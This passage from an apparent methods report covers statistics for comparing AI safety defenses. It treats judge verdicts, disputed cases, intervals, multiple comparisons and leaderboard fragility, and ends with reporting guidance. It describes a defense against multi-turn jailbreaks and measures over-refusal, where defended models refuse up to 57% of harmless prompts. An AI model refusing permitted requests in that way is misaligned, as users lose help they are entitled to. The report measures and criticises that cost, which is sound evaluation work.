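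| 0 | Harmful | 6, 2 | 1 | 0.8 points | 0.289 | 0.180 |

B has the lower harm rate in all 16 resolutions. The difference is significant at the 5% level in four of them with the exact test, in eight with the mid-p test and in none with Fisher's test.

The disputed output from B affects the p-value most. If the readers label it harmful and leave the other verdicts unchanged, the exact p-value rises from 0.021 to 0.065. Changing one of A's disputed verdicts raises it only to 0.039. The original count includes only one prompt on which B failed and A didn't, so adding a second doubles that number.

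The judge flagged all three of A's disputed outputs and passed B's, so its original verdicts favor B more than any of the other 15 resolutions. Reporting only the original p-value of 0.021 therefore gives the best case for B. It is fairer to report that B's harm rate was 0.8 to 1.6 points lower than A's, depending on how the disputed cases are decided, with exact p-values from 0.021 to 0.289.

Twenty disputed cases can be decided in over a million ways, but evaluators need to calculate only the two extremes. To get the best result for B, they count all of A's disputed outputs as harmful and all of B's as safe. To get the worst, they do the opposite.

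This range covers only the cases identified as disputed. If no one has read the other outputs, the true result can fall outside the range because of errors the judge makes consistently. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the raw verdicts favored the wrong model by 12.7 points, an error too large for a few unstable verdicts to explain.

### Why the resolutions are not equally likely

Four significant results out of 16 do not mean that the difference has a 25% chance of being significant. That would be true only if each disputed output were equally likely to be harmful or safe, independently of the others.

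The disputed cases may depend on one another because the same rule applies to all of them. Suppose all four outputs are partial answers with warnings. If such answers count as harmful, A has nine failures that B doesn't share, B has two that A doesn't share, and the exact p-value is 0.065. If they count as safe, those numbers fall to six and one, and the p-value is 0.125. These are the only two ways to treat all four outputs alike, and neither gives a significant difference. The original result holds only if A's partial answers are harmful and B's are safe, which would require a relevant difference between them.

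Some disputed cases may be more likely to be harmful than others, so evaluators can give each one a probability based on how often the judge flags it on repeated calls or how many readers call it harmful. If every disputed case has a probability of 50%, the estimated gap falls from 8 events to 6, as it did with repeated calls to the judge. The disputed cases hardly widen the margin of error, because they add a variance of only 1 to the roughly 9 from sampling prompts and outputs.

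The same probabilities also determine the chance that the exact test is significant, which requires at least two of A's three disputed cases to be harmful and B's one to be safe. If the cases are independent, this chance is 25% when each has a 50% probability of being harmful, 8% at 20%, and 18% at 80%. If all four cases have the same probability, the chance never exceeds about 26%, because raising that probability makes B's case more likely to be harmful as well as A's.

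To weight a disputed output, evaluators should take human-labelled outputs with similar flag rates and use the share that people found harmful. If the judge flags an output on half of its calls and people found one in five such outputs harmful, 20% is a better weight than 50%. The flag rate isn't the probability that an output is harmful, because a judge may flag an output on half of its calls even when it is plainly safe under the rule.

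### The fragility index

The fragility index, a standard measure in medical research, is the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for a significant result to lose its significance. Alexander, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility measures for typical cases*, trace the idea to a 1990 proposal by Feinstein, which Walsh and colleagues later turned into the current index. Oeding, Ayeni and colleagues (2024), in *Are orthopaedic randomized controlled trials as statistically fragile as portrayed?*, describe the index as a supplement to p-values and confidence intervals.

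The fragility index is often small. An abstract in *Proceedings of Réanimation 2019, the French Intensive Care Society International Congress* (2019) reports a median of 3 across 166 trials in anesthesia and critical care. *The Fragility Index in a Cohort of Pediatric Randomized Controlled Trials* (Matics, Khan and colleagues, 2017) reports a median of 7 across 17 trials.

In the 500-prompt comparison, the index is 1 with the exact McNemar test, because the result would lose significance if one changed verdict produced a second prompt on which only B fails. With Fisher's test, the same data don't give a significant result, so researchers instead count the changes that would make it significant. One more harmful output from A would be enough.

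Critics object that the index mostly repeats the p-value. *The weakness of fragility index exposed* cites simulations in which the index fell as the p-value rose, and grew with trial size even though the true response rates stayed the same. A low index also doesn't mean a test was badly planned. If the planning case used 4,670 prompts per defense and produced the expected 47 and 23 harmful outputs, the index would be only about six out of 9,340 outputs.

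Alexander and colleagues accept that the index and the p-value are closely related, but think counting individual cases makes the evidence easier to interpret. They are more concerned about which cases have to change. In their simulated trial, 20 of 400 treated patients and 15 of 400 control patients have an event. Changing seven patients' outcomes would make the difference significant, but all seven have to be control patients with events, who are only 1.9% of the participants. Their stochastic fragility index is therefore based on typical cases. By default, it is the smallest group size for which changing outcomes within the group could reverse the result in more than half of all possible groups.

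Typical cases are the wrong ones to examine when harms are rare. In the 500-prompt comparison, reversing any one of 490 of the 1,000 verdicts could make the difference non-significant. At least one of these verdicts appears in 74% of pairs, so the stochastic index is 2. But nearly all 490 are verdicts on outputs from B that everyone agrees are safe.

An earlier refinement by Baer and colleagues, which allows only sufficiently likely changes, suits safety tests better. Evaluators can apply it by counting changes only among the disputed verdicts. With this restriction, the index is still 1, because B's disputed output is one of the 490. Without that case, it would be 2. The index is most useful when reported with the number of disputed cases. In this comparison, four verdicts are disputed, and changing one could make the difference non-significant.

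### Intervals for the difference

A p-value doesn't tell readers how large the difference might be, so evaluators should also report a confidence interval. Miller proposes calculating it from the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent observations approximately follows a normal distribution. For a paired test, evaluators subtract B's result from A's on each prompt and estimate the standard error as

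standard error = √(variance of the differences / number of prompts)

The differences here are +1 on nine prompts, −1 on one and 0 on the other 490. The mean difference is 1.6 points, with a standard error of 0.63 points and a 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) of 0.4 to 2.8 points.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that intervals based on the normal approximation are usually too narrow in small tests, though they agree with Miller that evaluations need error bars and that paired comparisons are more precise. They simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals for a single model's accuracy contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

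The approximation fails most clearly for individual rates close to zero. B's harm rate of 0.6% gets an interval from −0.1% to 1.3%, but a harm rate can't be negative. If B had produced no harmful outputs, its standard error would be zero and the interval would have no width, which would wrongly imply that B never fails. For a defense with a true harm rate of 0.5%, a 95% normal interval from 500 prompts contains that rate about 91% of the time. At a true rate of 0.1%, it does so only 39% of the time, because most 500-prompt tests produce no harmful outputs and therefore give an interval that contains only zero.

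Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for single rates. It calculates the standard error from each possible true rate instead of from the observed rate, so it never goes below zero or shrinks to zero width. The interval for B runs from 0.2% to 1.7%, and for A from 1.2% to 3.9%. The difference can still be significant even though these intervals overlap, so evaluators need an interval for the difference itself.

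Newcombe's method combines the Wilson intervals for the two rates into an interval for their difference, and a second version accounts for pairing. The table compares both versions with other methods, using the original verdicts. The Bayesian method in the last row is explained below.

| Method | Uses pairing | 95% interval for A's rate minus B's |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | No | 0.1 to 3.1 points |
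| Newcombe | No | 0.1 to 3.3 points |
| Normal approximation (Miller) | Yes | 0.4 to 2.8 points |
| Newcombe | Yes | 0.3 to 3.2 points |
| Bayesian | Yes | 0.4 to 3.1 points |

The normal approximation is less inaccurate for the difference than for B's own rate. It mainly understates how large the difference could be. Miller's interval excludes zero in the same eight of the 16 resolutions that are significant with the mid-p test.

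Miller restricts the method to tests with many questions, but when harms are rare, the number of events matters more than the number of prompts. A test of 500 prompts is larger than the "few hundred" in the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper, yet B's interval still goes below zero. Bowyer and colleagues do not name a fixed cutoff because the size needed depends on the test.

Bootstrapping doesn't solve the problem. Evaluators draw prompts at random from the original test, with repeats, and recalculate the gap each time, for thousands of draws. Fiedler keeps both models' answers to each prompt together, which preserves the pairing. But the 500-prompt comparison has only one prompt on which B alone fails, and about 37% of the redrawn tests would leave it out. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow for small tests in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations.

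### A Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that A's true harm rate is higher than B's. Evaluators start with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible harm rate was before the test, and update it with the results. Bowyer and colleagues use a prior that treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. With this prior, after s harmful outputs in n prompts, the updated distribution for the harm rate is Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s), which is Beta(12, 490) for A and Beta(4, 498) for B.

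Evaluators then draw a few thousand random values from each distribution and subtract them in pairs. A's rate is higher in about 98% of draws, and 95% of the differences lie between 0.1 and 3.2 points. Bowyer and colleagues provide code for this method and for a more complex model they prefer for paired tests, which also estimates how strongly the two systems' results are correlated.

A simpler paired calculation uses only the discordant pairs and treats every possible share of A failures among them as equally plausible beforehand. If A fails on nine and B on one, the probability that A's share is above half, meaning that A is more harmful, is 99.4%. If B's disputed output counts as harmful, the split is nine against two and the probability is 98.1%. In the worst case for B, the split is six against two and the probability is 91.0%.

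Evaluators can average these probabilities over the 16 resolutions, weighting each resolution by how likely it is. With equal weights, the average is 96.9%. Evaluators can't average p-values this way, because the result is not a p-value. A p-value also isn't the chance that the defenses are equally safe.

The probability that A is more harmful depends on the prior. Evaluators who doubt that any defense is much better than another might use a prior equivalent to having already seen four discordant pairs in each direction. This lowers the probability from 99.4% to 96.8% with the original verdicts and from 91.0% to 83.4% in the worst case. Even a seemingly neutral prior that treats all harm rates as equally plausible affects estimates for rare events, raising B's average estimated rate from the observed 0.6% to 0.8%.

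The same reasoning helps explain why Fisher's test is so cautious. Bowyer and colleagues cite Altham's 1969 result that the test corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with a very conservative prior. Here, that prior has the same effect as adding one harmful output to B's results and one safe output to A's. The added harmful output makes a considerable difference because B has only three.

### Equivalence and non-inferiority

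Two defenses can differ in safety even when a test finds no significant difference. In the planning case, one defense is twice as harmful as the other, but a test with 500 separate prompts per defense misses this about 93% of the time. In the worst case for B in the 500-prompt comparison, the exact p-value is 0.289 and the paired Newcombe interval runs from −0.5 to 2.3 points, so the defenses could be equally safe or A's harm rate could be more than two points higher.

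To support a claim that two defenses are equally safe for practical purposes, evaluators choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They can claim equivalence if the whole interval for the difference lies within the margin in both directions. They have to set the margin before the test, because afterward they could choose one just wide enough to fit the interval. Kaur's reporting template for safety tests similarly requires evaluators to fix in advance the smallest difference they want to detect.

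The margin also has to be small compared with the harm rates. If two defenses each produce three harmful outputs in 500, all on different prompts, the difference is zero, but the 95% interval runs from −1.2 to 1.2 points, so the test can't show equivalence even within one point. A one-point margin would be too wide anyway, since it would treat harm rates of 0.6% and 1.6% as equivalent.

Evaluators often need to show only that a new defense isn't meaningfully worse than the old one, for example because it is cheaper or refuses fewer harmless requests. This is a non-inferiority test, and only one end of the interval matters. If both defenses have a true harm rate of 0.5% and the margin (the largest acceptable increase) is 0.25 percentage points, showing non-inferiority with 80% power takes about 12,500 separate prompts per defense.

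Disputed cases can leave a superiority claim in doubt without affecting a non-inferiority claim. Suppose that before the 500-prompt comparison, evaluators had set a non-inferiority margin of half a point for B. In the worst of the 16 resolutions, the upper limit of the interval puts B's harm rate 0.49 points above A's, and in the other 15 the limit is lower. The evaluators could therefore claim non-inferiority however the readers settled the disputed cases, although B is significantly safer in only four of the 16 resolutions.

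Judge errors are more dangerous in equivalence and non-inferiority tests than in tests for a difference, because equal error rates on both defenses shrink the observed gap and can make unequal defenses look equivalent. A judge that flagged outputs at random would give any two defenses the same rate on average, so a large enough test would find them equivalent whether or not they were. Evaluators need human labels to show that the judge can tell harmful outputs from harmless ones before they claim equivalence or non-inferiority from its verdicts. They should also compare the margin with the gap after correcting for judge errors.

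## Ranking several defenses and reporting the result

Evaluators who test ten defenses instead of two have 45 pairs to compare instead of one. They also tend to single out the defense with the lowest measured harm rate, and chance has often lowered that rate more than the others.

### What luck does to a ranking

Suppose ten defenses all have a true harm rate of 1% and fail independently, and a perfect judge labels 500 outputs from each. Each defense produces five harmful outputs on average, but the lowest of the ten counts averages about 2 and the highest about 9. A typical set of counts would be 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 9. The measured harm rates in this ranking run from 0.4% to 1.8%, so the first defense looks more than four times as safe as the last.

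The top-ranked defense's measured harm rate is too low because evaluators picked that defense for its low count of harmful outputs. On 500 new prompts, it would produce about five harmful outputs, like the other defenses.

A real advantage is also hard to detect in such a comparison. If one defense has a true harm rate of 0.5% and the other nine have 1%, the better one has the sole lowest count in only about 31% of tests and ties for lowest in another 22%. In the remaining 47%, a defense with twice its true harm rate has the lowest count.

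### Correcting for 45 comparisons

In the typical set of counts, the lowest and highest are 2 and 9 failures. If the two defenses fail on different prompts, the mid-p McNemar test gives p = 0.039. Evaluators who tested only this pair would report a significant difference between two equally safe defenses. If they tested all 45 pairs at the 5% level, they would find at least one false difference about 54% of the time with the mid-p test and 38% of the time with the exact test.

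The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For 45 comparisons, the threshold falls from 5% to 0.11%. Holm's method gives the same protection and can find more differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

Either correction makes differences harder to detect when harms are rare. If one defense produces no harmful outputs on 500 prompts, the other must produce at least 11 for the exact test to pass the stricter threshold. In the planning case, the required sample rises from 4,670 to about 10,000 prompts per defense.

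Evaluators need fewer prompts if they make fewer comparisons. Testing only whether each of nine new defenses improves on an existing one takes nine comparisons and about 7,800 prompts per defense. Evaluators can also use a first test to choose the best-performing new defense, then compare it with the existing one on fresh prompts. The second test is a single comparison, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons, and 4,670 prompts are enough.

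Evaluators have to correct for every comparison they made, including those they don't publish. The exact p-value of 0.021 in the 500-prompt comparison would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for two comparisons but not for three. If B was the best of three candidates that the developer compared with A, the difference is no longer significant.

### Intervals for ranks, and ties

Evaluators can also compute a confidence interval for a defense's rank. They resample the prompts, as in the bootstrap for a single difference, randomly draw one of the judge's repeated verdicts for each output, and rank the defenses. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of a defense's ranks is its interval, which reflects random variation in both the prompts and the verdicts.

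Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, used this kind of resampling to test which adjacent models in a ranking can be distinguished. Four judges compared ten models' answers with a fixed reference answer, and each judge repeated every comparison ten times at temperature zero. The prompts included the 500 in Arena-Hard, a benchmark of general quality rather than safety.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, two calls on the same comparison disagreed 4.9% of the time, yet the top model, the top three and the top five were the same in all ten runs. However, a one-sided test could not separate six of the nine pairs of adjacent models with 95% confidence. Resampling only the prompts also left six pairs unresolved, while resampling only the verdicts left three. A ranking can therefore stay almost the same when the judging is repeated and still depend heavily on which prompts are in the test.

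These intervals don't cover the choice of judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 put about 8 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. (A length limit had cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers, which may account for some of the disagreement.)

When events are rare, the bootstrap is as unreliable for ranks as for a single difference. Evaluators can instead draw true rates from each defense's posterior distribution and rank the defenses in each draw. For the typical set of ten counts, with a uniform prior, the leader has the lowest true rate in about 47% of draws, and the 95% interval for its rank runs from 1st to about 7th.

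Ayyagari recommends calling two models that are next to each other in a ranking tied when a paired test finds no clear difference between them, and warns against two shortcuts. Checking whether the models' individual intervals overlap produces too many ties, partly because it ignores that the models answered the same prompts. Comparing each model only with the reference produces too few ties. Models that beat the reference 80% and 78% of the time are both clearly better than it, but may be indistinguishable from each other. Likewise, evidence that two defenses each improve on an undefended model doesn't show which is better.

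A test may also fail to separate defense A from B and B from C but find a clear difference between A and C. A table can show this by marking A with "a", B with "ab" and C with "b", where a shared letter means the test did not separate those defenses. In the ten-defense example, all ten would get the same letter after correction.

### Rankings that depend on a few judgments

In the ten-defense example, one changed verdict out of 5,000 can create a tie for first place, and two can put a different defense first. Much larger rankings can be just as fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the ranking.

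On Chatbot Arena, removing two of 57,477 human votes was enough to change which model came first. Both votes were losses by one version of GPT-4 to models ranked 43rd and 45th. In a version judged by a language model, removing nine of 49,938 verdicts had the same effect. First place was harder to change on MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions. It took removing 92 of 3,355 votes when experts judged, and 40 of 2,400 verdicts when a language model did.

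The results show how narrow the lead is, but they don't mean that losing two random votes would change the leader, because the method looks for the most damaging votes. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in seven datasets, where fewer than 1% of comparisons could substantially affect which models were in the top places. It also found that removing an influential model could reorder the rest. Harm rates on a fixed set of prompts avoid this second problem, because each defense's rate doesn't depend on which others are tested.

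A close ranking can change between runs even when the judge is very consistent. In Ayyagari's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts between calls, but two models were nearly tied for fifth place, so the top five differed in at least 36% of pairs of runs.

### Reading a published table

*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defense against attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. The defense trains a model to assess the user's intent and write a decision, such as "comply" or "refuse", before each reply. In the "self reward" version, a simple rule checks the decision during training, while in the "external reward" version, a judge scores the reply.

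The table shows results for Alibaba's Qwen3 8B with these two versions and two earlier defenses, MUSE-D and MTSA. Harm rates are converted from the published safe rates and given in percent with 95% margins. The mean covers five test sets with 3,738 conversations in total, including MHJ (537 attacks by people) and CoSafe (1,400 conversations). XSTest (250 prompts) and XSB (340 prompts) measure over-refusal.

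| Defense | Mean harm | MHJ harm | CoSafe harm | XSTest refusals | XSB refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self reward | 6.6 ± 0.9 | 24.8 ± 3.6 | 0.7 ± 0.4 | 26.4 ± 5.4 | 56.8 ± 5.2 |
| External reward | 12.4 ± 1.1 | 36.9 ± 4.0 | 1.6 ± 0.7 | 16.8 ± 4.6 | 42.6 ± 5.2 |
| MUSE-D | 14.3 ± 1.2 | 38.5 ± 4.1 | 2.6 ± 0.8 | 20.4 ± 5.0 | 40.9 ± 5.2 |
| MTSA | 15.2 ± 1.3 | 29.1 ± 3.8 | 2.2 ± 0.8 | 38.4 ± 6.0 | 53.5 ± 5.3 |

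The self-reward version's lead over MUSE-D in mean harm is 7.7 points, or about ten standard errors, so it would remain significant after correction for any realistic number of comparisons. Ma and colleagues also had five more judges score the results, and the self-reward version ranked first or second in all 25 combinations of judge and test set.

Its 4.3-point lead over MTSA on MHJ may be due to chance. A test that ignores pairing gives a p-value of about 0.11, and MTSA leads by three points under Qwen3Guard, one of the additional judges. A paired test could still find a significant difference if the two defenses' results differed on fewer than about 26% of the conversations, but the published totals don't show how often they differed.

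Ma and colleagues are arguably too cautious about the external-reward version. They call it comparable to MUSE-D, the strongest earlier defense, because its mean lead is small and the intervals overlap on every test set. Its mean harm rate is 1.9 points lower than MUSE-D's, and although the intervals for the two means also overlap, the difference has a p-value of about 0.02 even without pairing. That difference would not be significant after correction for three comparisons, and the two means are almost identical under Qwen3Guard, so it is fair to describe the external-reward version's harm rate as "probably lower."

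The CoSafe column is closest to the rare events in this report. The self-reward version gave about 10 harmful replies in 1,400 conversations and the external-reward version about 22. If those fell on different conversations, the exact p-value is 0.050, right at the threshold. But the choice of judge matters far more than the margins suggest. These are the self-reward version's harm rates on CoSafe with each judge:

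| Judge | Measured harm rate |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.1% |
| GPT-5 mini (main judge) | 0.7% |
| HarmBench classifier | 3.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.8% |
| StrongREJECT | 26.0% |

The margin of 0.4 points accounts only for the sampling of conversations. Ma and colleagues describe the correlations between the judges' verdicts as positive but moderate, and argue that a stricter judge raises every defense's rate and leaves the ranking mostly unchanged. The self-reward version does keep its position, but the earlier defenses don't. MUSE-D does better than MTSA under three of the five further judges and worse under the other two. The HarmBench classifier also reverses the order of the two new versions on CoSafe, by half a point. The classifier isn't an independent judge of the external-reward version, because it supplied the reward during that version's training.

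The ranking has two other limits. The 516 conversations in one test set combine five kinds of attack with only about a hundred requests, so the intervals for that set, which treat the conversations as independent, are probably too narrow. On another model, Llama 3.1 8B, the external-reward version has the lower mean harm rate, 7.1% against 9.6%, so neither version is safer in general.

### Harm and over-refusal together

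The self-reward version answers fewer harmful requests than MUSE-D but refuses more harmless ones. Without any defense, Qwen3 8B refuses 7.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 15.6% of those in XSB. With the self-reward version, it refuses 26.4% and 56.8%. Its refusal rate on XSB is 15.9 points higher with the self-reward version than with MUSE-D, which is a statistically clear difference. The six-point difference on XSTest is not statistically clear (the p-value is about 0.11).

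The self-reward version is easier to compare with MTSA because it has a lower mean harm rate and refuses less on XSTest, with no clear difference between the two on XSB. When one defense is better on one rate and at least as good on the other, evaluators can prefer it without deciding how much each kind of error matters.

When a defense lowers the harm rate but raises the over-refusal rate, the trade-off depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose a defense cuts the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% and raises the over-refusal rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. Among a million requests, it prevents five harmful answers and causes about 1,000 more refusals of harmless requests, or 200 for each harmful answer prevented. That many refusals may be acceptable to prevent weapons instructions but not to prevent mild insults.

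A combined helpfulness score can hide an increase in refusals of harmless requests. Ma and colleagues plot safety against a score that averages compliance on XSTest with a rating of conversation quality and leaves out XSB, the other over-refusal test. The self-reward version scores 74 and MUSE-D scores 69, because the self-reward version's conversations are rated higher, even though it refuses more harmless requests on both tests.

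Each rate needs its own interval and sample size. A claim that a defense is better on harm and no worse on over-refusal needs no correction for making two tests, because both tests have to succeed. This requirement lowers the chance of success to 64% if the tests are independent and each has 80% power. A claim that a defense is better on at least one of the two rates does need a correction.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 also reports both harm and over-refusal rates. If its stated margins are 95% margins, the 1.12-point gap in harm rates between Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 is more than seven standard errors, so it remains significant after correcting for the ten pairwise comparisons among the card's five models. The harm rates alone support the claim that Opus 5 was flagged more often, but a claim about harm depends on Anthropic's expert review. Neither the harm rates nor the review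 shows that Opus 5 is worse overall, because the models' over-refusal rates also differ.

### What to report

Readers can check a ranking only if they know how evaluators produced it. The table lists what a report should contain and gives the known details of the 500-prompt comparison as an example.

| Item | Example or explanation |
|---|---|
| Counts and denominators | 11 of 500 for A and 3 of 500 for B; 9 prompts where the judge flagged only A, 1 where it flagged only B, 2 where it flagged both |
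| Attempts per prompt | One output per prompt, with no selection among outputs |
| Judge version and settings | Exact version, full instructions, temperature and any limit on reasoning |
| Repeated calls | Number of calls per output, and how many outputs received mixed verdicts |
| Judge errors for each defense | Correct flags, false flags, missed events and correct passes, counted separately for A and B |
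| Disputed cases | Three from A and one from B, with the reason for each dispute |
| Planned margin and comparisons | A non-inferiority margin of half a point and one planned comparison, both fixed before the test |
| Range across resolutions | B lower by 0.8 to 1.6 points; exact p-values from 0.021 to 0.289 |
| Over-refusal | The same information for harmless prompts |

Ayyagari recommends at least five calls per output and judges from at least two model families. He also advises publishing every verdict so that others can calculate their own intervals. A judge can look more consistent than it is if the provider answers repeated calls with a stored response, so evaluators should turn this feature off where they can. A model's public name is not always enough to identify the judge, because the provider may change the system behind it.

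### Which wording the evidence permits

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim. "The judge flagged 11 outputs from A and 3 from B" describes the test. "B's harm rate is lower" is an inference about prompts and outputs beyond the test. "B is safer" is an evaluation, which also requires that the harm rate measures what people mean by safety. Evaluators often make the third kind of claim when they have evidence only for the first.

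| Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|
| The difference is significant after correction in every resolution of the disputed cases, and people have checked the judge's errors on both defenses | "lower" |
| People have made the same check and every resolution favors the same defense, but the difference is significant only in some | "probably lower", with the range |
| The difference is not significant in any resolution | "not distinguished" |
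| In every resolution, the interval rules out an increase larger than a margin fixed before the test | "no worse by more than the margin" |
| Nobody has checked the judge's errors on each defense | "flagged less often" |
| Neither defense gave a harmful output | an upper limit for each, and no ranking |

The last row covers clean results like those that Kaur analyzed. "Not distinguished" doesn't mean "equally safe", which takes an equivalence test.

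A result can justify more than one of these phrases. In the 500-prompt comparison, B's harm rate is "probably lower" and also "no worse by more than half a point", provided the evaluators planned that margin and made no other comparisons. If A and B were two of ten defenses and the evaluators tested all 45 pairs, they would have to replace "probably lower" with "not distinguished".

An abstract could state the original result in one sentence: "On 500 harmful prompts with one output each, B's harm rate was probably lower than A's, since B produced 3 or 4 harmful outputs and A produced 8 to 11, depending on four cases our readers could not settle."
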